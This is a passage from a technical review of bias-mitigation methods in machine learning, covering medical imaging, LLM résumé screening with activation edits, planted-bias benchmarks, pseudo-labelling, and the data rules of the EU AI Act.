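The gap at the original hospital in Boston poorly predicts the gap elsewhere, so Yang and colleagues tried choosing models by leakage instead. They trained a linear attacker on each frozen encoder and found that picking the model with the least leakage gave smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, gradient reversal had the smallest average gap at the new hospitals. This is the best evidence for adversarial removal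 under a change of data, and it fits the method's origin in domain adaptation.

The statistical support is weaker than it looks. The averages cover 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, yet Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-117}$ for gradient reversal compared with standard training. A rank test that compares 42 values with 42 others cannot give a p-value below $10^{-25}$, so they probably counted random resamples of the results as independent observations. All the models in this comparison also learned from the same Boston data. MEDFAIR found no significant advantage for its adversarial methods on new data, so answering the question will require tests of models trained on data from more hospitals.

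Removing the attribute may also be the wrong aim for some diseases. Yang and colleagues point out that sex affects breast cancer risk, so a model that ignores it would be less accurate because it lacks medically relevant information.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Researchers can test whether a model uses race or gender by submitting the same résumé under different names. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using 111 real résumés for information technology jobs. The names and pronouns indicated that the applicant was Black or white and male or female, and a language model decided whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

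These instructions worked in a simple prompt, where interview rates differed by less than 2 points between Black and white applicants on four models with public weights. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, the difference for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of 6 to 9 points. All the differences favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. They persisted after the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity from Meta's text.

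The differences disappeared when the commercial models explained their decisions, but returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the explanations mentioned race or gender, including those for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the applicant's name.

Karvonen and Marks also edited the four public models internally, using a relative of linear erasure that leaves the weights unchanged:

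1. They ran the model on short artificial texts about people of different races and genders, and averaged its internal vectors for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction $u$ for race and another for gender.
3. They computed the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along $u$.
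4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every internal vector $v$ to that midpoint, at every layer and every word or word fragment:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u$$

The edit reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point, even though the directions came from artificial texts rather than résumés. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. However, Karvonen and Marks cite another 2025 study, on smaller models, in which a similar edit roughly halved the bias and generalised poorly to other prompts.

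On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the edit lowered scores by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A simpler version that set the position along $u$ to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The test compares an edit combined with instructions to instructions alone, and does not include an adversary, a fairness penalty or any other change to training. The résumés also have no correct hiring decisions, so the test measures dependence on race and gender but not whether the model chose the right candidates.

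The edit may have changed more than the use of race and gender. In the realistic setting, it raised the average interview rate of Gemma-3 12B from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks say that such shifts mainly reflect the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point difference by raising one group to the other's level would raise the average by only 6 points. The rate must therefore have risen for both groups, for reasons unrelated to the difference between them. A control that moved the vectors by the same amount in a random direction would show how much of the shift comes from disturbing the model at all, but the main results don't include one.

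## Planted-bias experiments with the attribute labelled, unlabelled or unknown

A model trained on data from hospitals or employers may use cues that nobody has thought to check, so researchers also run experiments with biases they plant themselves. For example, they might give most images of each digit the same colour, then test on images in which every combination of digit and colour is equally common. Because they know the colour of every image, they can give a method these labels, withhold them, or label one planted bias and leave several others unlabelled. The review by Li and colleagues found that work without attribute labels is rare, although many attributes in real data are unlabelled.

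*Learning from Failure* concludes that a bias does damage only if it is easier to learn than the task. In one experiment, 99% of the training images showed the digit in its usual colour. A standard network then recognised 50.3% of the test digits, compared with 96.4% after training on images without the bias. When the researchers instead trained the network to name the colour, with the digit as the bias attribute, accuracy was almost 100% with or without the bias.

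The training curves support this. When colour was the bias, the loss on images with the usual colour quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only afterwards. When the roles were reversed, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

### Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice

The *Learning from Failure* method uses this difference in timing in place of attribute labels. It trains two networks at once. One learns to rely on the bias as much as possible, and the other concentrates on the images that the biased network gets wrong. The biased network minimises the *generalised cross-entropy*

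$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.7$, the factor is 0.96 for an image whose label already has a probability of 0.95, and 0.12 for one at 0.05. Training therefore reinforces whatever the network finds easy. Each batch goes through three steps:

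1. The biased network takes a step that lowers its generalised cross-entropy.
2. Each image receives a weight, by the formula that feature swapping later adopted, which is high where the biased network does much worse than the other one.
3. The other network takes a step that lowers its weighted cross-entropy.

The method needs the unusual loss to work well. At 99% bias, it reached 74.0% accuracy on the test digits, but only 49.9% when the biased network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy instead. A network trained that way also partly learns the digits' shapes, so its errors are a poor guide to which images conflict with the bias.

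At 99.5% bias, the method, which used no attribute labels, raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%, while Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%. For hair colour in CelebA, accuracy averaged over the four combinations of hair colour and sex was 70.3% with standard training, 84.2% with the method and 85.4% with Group DRO, which again used attribute labels.

The method still needs some bias-conflicting examples, and it cannot identify why an example is hard. Networks also tend to learn wrongly labelled examples late in training, so the weights would emphasise those too.

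Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure. They train a standard network for a limited time and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it misclassifies. They then train a new network with extra weight on those examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i(\theta)$$

On CelebA, the set $E$ contained 95% of the blond men, who made up 9.4% of the set but 0.9% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%. Group DRO, which used attribute labels, reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy and 92.9% average accuracy.

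Which examples from each group are in the error set $E$ hardly matters. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Liu and colleagues replaced every example in $E$ with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The error set therefore works as a rough substitute for group labels. The length of the first training run matters much more, because a network that trains too long memorises the rare examples and makes few errors on them.

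### Seven methods and seven planted biases

Both of these experiments test one bias at a time. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built a harder test called Biased MNIST. Each image is a grid of nine cells with the digit in one cell. Seven properties are correlated with the digit: its colour, its position, the background colour, the shape and colour of distracting objects, and the pattern and colour of a texture. Each property takes the value usually paired with the digit in 70% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images, the rate expected by chance.

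Shrestha and colleagues compared standard training with seven methods, using the same network for all of them on each dataset. Besides Group DRO, *Learning from Failure* and the adversarial *Learning Not to Learn*, they tested four others:

- Group upweighting divides each example's loss by the size of its group.
- RUBi trains a side branch to predict the label from the bias attribute alone, and gives more weight to examples on which this branch fails.
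- Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation on which the same decision layer is the best one in every group.
- Spectral decoupling penalises large network outputs, which is meant to stop one dominant feature from blocking the learning of others.

They also used CelebA hair colour and GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs in which some answers are much rarer than others. The table gives accuracy with equal weight for each group or, for GQA-OOD, for common and rare answers.

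| Method | Attribute labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Group upweighting | yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| RUBi | yes | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | yes | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
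| *Learning from Failure* | no | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

On CelebA, which has one well-known bias, three of the five methods with attribute labels beat standard training by about 7 or 8 points. The adversarial method did not beat it. On the other two datasets, every method with attribute labels did worse than standard training, while *Learning from Failure* beat it by almost 15 points on the digits.

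The Biased MNIST figures for the five labelled methods are averages over seven experiments, each with a different bias labelled. When digit colour was the labelled bias, standard training was 36 points more accurate on digits of the usual colour than on the rest. Group upweighting cut this difference to 4 points, but the network still relied on the biases that had no label. The difference for background colour, for example, stayed at about 32 points, and overall accuracy fell from 42.0% to 19.4%.

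Some successes also don't show in the averages. RUBi reached 49.5% when the labelled bias was the colour of the distracting objects, and *Learning Not to Learn* reached 44.1% when it was their shape. Concluding that attribute labels were useless here would therefore be too strong.

### More labels, more groups

Hidden biases cannot explain all of the poor results, because two methods got worse when Shrestha and colleagues labelled more of the biases, up to all seven. Group DRO's accuracy dropped from 25.2% with one labelled bias to 16.6% with seven. *Learning Not to Learn* dropped from 44.1% to about 10%, the level of random guessing, once two were labelled. With all seven labelled, only group upweighting, at 44.0%, did better than standard training.

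The number of groups is one reason. Ten digits and seven properties with ten values each give $10^8$ combinations, far more than there are images. Most groups are empty or contain a single image, and the loss on one image is a very noisy measure of how well the model does on a group. Group DRO also did worse with many groups on GQA-OOD. It was 46.9% accurate, slightly better than standard training, when the groups were common and rare answers, but only 19.4% accurate with 133,328 groups.

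The adversarial method's collapse probably has another cause. The digit by itself predicts each planted property 70% of the time, so each added property pushes the encoder further towards discarding the digit. A high adversary weight causes the same failure. A lower weight might have prevented it, but Shrestha and colleagues chose the settings for Biased MNIST in a single run with one labelled bias and kept them when they added more. The experiment shows that the methods do not extend to several biases without new tuning, but leaves open whether they could with it.

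Whether a network uses a bias also depends on its architecture. The networks made little use of the digit's position, and their accuracy differed by 2 to 9 points between usual and unusual positions. Adding layers that give the network each pixel's coordinates increased the differences to 11 to 26 points.

### A result that did not replicate

*Learning from Failure* was the best method on the digits and the worst on CelebA, where Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce its published result. With the original setting of $q = 0.7$, it classified 86% of blond men correctly but did badly on the other three groups. Setting $q = 0.1$ gave the best average over groups, 77.8%, but classified only 46.1% of blond men correctly.

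The results disagree partly because the baselines differ. Standard training had an accuracy of 70.3% in the original paper and 80.3% in the replication, with the same type of network and the same measure. The published improvement of 14 points would have been only 4 against the stronger baseline. Liu and colleagues did get the method to work on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 77.2%. They chose its settings by worst-group accuracy instead of the average over groups. The method can evidently help blond men, but it reduces accuracy for other groups by an amount that depends heavily on how the developer tunes it.

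The CelebA and GQA-OOD results in the comparison also come from one run each, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Labels hidden in the validation data

Tuning requires a validation set and a score, and both can bring attribute labels back in. Shrestha and colleagues varied the score to see how much this matters:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

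Here $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the data and $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on it. With $\alpha = 1$ the score is ordinary accuracy, and with $\alpha = 0$ every group counts equally. If one of two groups makes up 99% of the data, its weight is 99% at $\alpha = 1$, 50% at $\alpha = 0$ and 1% at $\alpha = -1$. Nine versions of each method were trained, and the best was picked by each score. For group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, accuracy on blond men varied widely depending on the score used to pick the version. It varied least for *Learning Not to Learn* and invariant risk minimisation, neither of which improved on standard training.

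Liu and colleagues measured the effect on methods that use no attribute labels in training. One of them, CVaR DRO, minimises the average loss on whichever fraction of examples currently has the highest loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data for two ways of choosing the settings:

| Method | CelebA, chosen by average accuracy | CelebA, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average accuracy | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group |
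|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 36.1% | 64.4% | 62.0% | 75.9% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 24.4% | 77.2% | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 40.6% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 86.7% |

Computing worst-group accuracy requires a group label for every validation example. When tuned without these labels, *Just Train Twice* loses half its accuracy on blond men. It then does worse than standard training tuned with the labels, which reached 47.2% on CelebA and 72.6% on Waterbirds. For these methods, the labels used to choose the model matter more than the training method.

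The same qualification applies to the success of *Learning from Failure* on Biased MNIST. Shrestha and colleagues chose the method's settings on validation images without the planted biases. To collect such images, a developer has to know what the biases are.

A method can depend on attribute labels yet need only a few of them. *Just Train Twice* kept its CelebA result with 993 labelled validation photographs, a twentieth of the usual number, while Group DRO needs labels for all 162,770 training photographs. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough, but half that number lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. Very small validation sets are risky because they contain few examples of the rarest groups. If blond men are as scarce among the 993 photographs as in the training data, there are about eight of them, and one more error lowers their measured accuracy by 12 points.

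### Several known biases

Newer work has made progress on several biases at once, provided that all of them have labels. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, planted two biases in digit images, the colour of the digit and the colour of the background. Their training has two stages:

1. A separate encoder learns to predict each bias attribute. The main network's representation $z$ is added to a weighted sum of these encoders' outputs, and the decision layer predicts the digit from the total. Since the total already contains the colours, $z$ has less to gain from encoding them.
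2. The decision layer now receives only $z$. For each bias $j$, let $l_j$ be the part of its encoder's output that is perpendicular to $z$. Training minimises

$$L_y + \lambda\sum_j \big(\nabla_z L_y\cdot l_j\big)^2$$

The penalty is small when moving $z$ slightly in a bias direction would not change the task loss. It covers only small movements, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained network ignores the attribute, although the paper describes the result as provable invariance.

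When 99% of the training images had the usual colours, Dwivedi and colleagues' method reached 74.6% accuracy on unbiased test images. BAdd, an earlier method for multiple biases, reached 69.5%, while EnD reached 25.7% and standard training 25.5%. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that labels for every bias, which their method needs, are hard to obtain in many real applications.

Separate treatment of each attribute can also miss their combination. Suppose a representation records only whether someone is either a young man or an older woman. If the four combinations of sex and age are equally common, this reveals nothing about sex alone or age alone, but together with either one it reveals the other. Nicollier and colleagues therefore match the representations of all four combinations to the same target distribution. They tested this on CelebA with attractiveness as the label. The table gives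 accuracy and equalized odds gaps in points:

| Attributes used in training | Accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap across all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 31.2 | 20.1 | 29.0 |
| Sex | 75.9% | 6.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| Sex and age separately | 77.7% | 26.1 | 15.7 | 22.9 |
| Sex and age jointly | 75.2% | 13.3 | 11.5 | 12.8 |

All three gaps were smaller with joint treatment than with separate treatment, but accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Treating sex alone gave almost the same gap across the four groups as joint treatment did. Adding age mostly made the gap by age smaller and the gap by sex larger. The joint approach also needs enough examples of every combination of attributes, and ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations.

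Choosing when to stop training still requires labels, because selecting for accuracy alone can lead to a version with a much larger gap. Nicollier and colleagues trained an encoder from scratch to remove information about sex. After 49 passes through the data, its accuracy was 72.0% and the gap was 3.2 points. After 200 passes, accuracy had risen to 75.8%, but the gap had grown to 31.7 points.

### Guessing the attribute labels

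If nobody has labelled the attribute, a method can guess the labels, called *pseudo-labels*, and treat them as true. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, use pseudo-labels to find a less biased network inside a standard one. They leave the weights unchanged and learn a switch for each neuron or filter that keeps or removes it. The objective counts rare combinations of class label and attribute more heavily and penalises information about the attribute in the representation.

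In the version without attribute labels, a second network trains for one pass through CelebA, and its prediction for each photograph becomes the pseudo-label. Like *Learning from Failure*, this assumes that a network learns the bias first. Accuracy on unbiased data rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, or to 85.1% without an unbiased validation set to choose among the candidate subnetworks. The averages come from the three best seeds, so a typical run may do worse.

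A validation set mattered more on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the bias attribute is whether a comment mentions a sensitive group. This test used true attribute labels in training. Worst-group accuracy was 59.6% for the original network, 67.9% for the last subnetwork from training, and 80.4% for the subnetwork chosen on validation data.

The method still struggles with several biases. On digits with a different background colour on each side, the final subnetwork from training raised accuracy only from 58.2% to 60.3%. Retraining its weights raised accuracy to 70.6%, but accuracy was only 13.7% on digits that conflicted with both colours. De Moura Matos and colleagues also point out that the method can succeed only if a less biased subnetwork exists.

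Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, look for the bias among visual concepts. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, together with an encoder that describes each image by a set of concepts. The pseudo-labels come from the following steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the task label from the concepts.
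2. In each class, keep the images that this classifier labels most confidently, and average each concept over them.
3. Score each concept by how strongly its average pushes the classifier towards one label. Treat the concepts with high scores in both classes as the bias.
4. Combine these concepts into a score for each image and apply a threshold.

Group DRO then uses the pseudo-labels to define its groups. The full method also has separate branches for the task and the bias, and a further set of automatically inferred groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.4% under standard training to 91.8%. Zhao and colleagues also compare this with published figures for other methods, such as 81.1% for *Just Train Twice*. The comparison with their own standard training is more informative, because the published figures were obtained with different networks.

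All disentanglement without labels needs assumptions, and the scoring step adds another by treating the concept that best predicts the label as the bias. That concept could be the task itself. In a dataset where hair colour is easier to learn than sex, the method might mark hair colour as the bias. On CelebA it seems to have found the right concept, since changing it made the generated faces look like the other sex. Zhao and colleagues still picked the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires true attribute labels.

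The methods in this section therefore all need some knowledge about the bias, though they need it at different points:

| Method | Attribute labels in training | Labels or unbiased data to choose the model | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Failure*, *Just Train Twice* | none | yes | the bias is easier to learn than the task |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | every bias | fixed settings | the biases are separable from the task |
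| Nicollier and colleagues | every bias | yes, when training from scratch | every combination has enough examples |
| De Moura Matos and colleagues | true labels or pseudo-labels | optional, but can add over 12 points | a less biased subnetwork exists |
| Zhao and colleagues | pseudo-labels | yes | confident predictions reveal the bias |

### Wrong attribute labels

Pseudo-labels are often wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' CelebA training data, they matched the true attribute for 98.7% of the images in one combination of hair colour and sex, but for only 50.3% in another. To find out how much such errors matter, the researchers trained the same two-branch system with random, inferred and true attribute labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

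| Dataset | Standard training | Random labels | Pseudo-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 67.4% | 68.5% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| Waterbirds | 75.0% | 75.3% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| Coloured digits | 9.4% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 92.8% |

Random labels gave about the same result as standard training on the two photographic datasets. This is expected, because random labelling gives each group the same mixture of men and women, so Group DRO has no group with unusually high loss to prioritise. Pseudo-labels recovered nearly all the benefit of true labels on CelebA, but only about half on Waterbirds.

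Even with a modest error rate, mislabelled examples can outnumber correct ones in a rare group. The CelebA training data contains 1,387 blond men and roughly 23,000 blond women. If a tenth of the sex labels are wrong, the group labelled "blond men" contains about 1,250 men and 2,300 women. Group DRO then gives extra weight to a group that is nearly two-thirds women, whom the network already classifies well. Errors in the other direction do much less harm, because 140 men among more than 20,000 women barely change that group's average loss. Developers therefore need to know how many of the people assigned to the smallest group belong there, which overall label accuracy doesn't show.

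Wrong labels in the validation data are a further problem because they distort the score used to choose the model. The experiment with random labels does not test this, because Zhao and colleagues measured validation accuracy with the true groups.

### Who may hold the labels

Developers may lack attribute labels because the law restricts collecting them. European Union data protection law generally forbids organisations to process *special categories* of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, but the ordinary rules on personal data apply to them.

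Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers may process special categories of data to detect and correct bias where this is "strictly necessary", under several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents who has access.
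- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

The Digital Omnibus package amended the Act in 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the package extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where the processing is necessary and proportionate.

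The experiments are relevant to the condition about other data. Methods that train without attribute labels lose much of their benefit if the validation data is also unlabelled, so there is a good case for collecting at least a small labelled set. A provider could hardly argue that it needed real labels if these methods worked equally well without any. The case for labelling a whole training set is weaker where a few hundred validation labels achieve most of the improvement.

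The developer also doesn't need to see anyone's attributes to select a model. A separate auditor could hold the labelled validation set, receive each candidate model's predictions and return only its worst-group accuracy. The same arrangement could work during training if the auditor returned each group's average loss, although Group DRO would need answers far more often, and each answer reveals a little about the labels. Article 10(5) bans other parties from accessing special-category data held under it, so a provider could not use that article to pass such data to an outside auditor. The auditor would need its own lawful source of labels.
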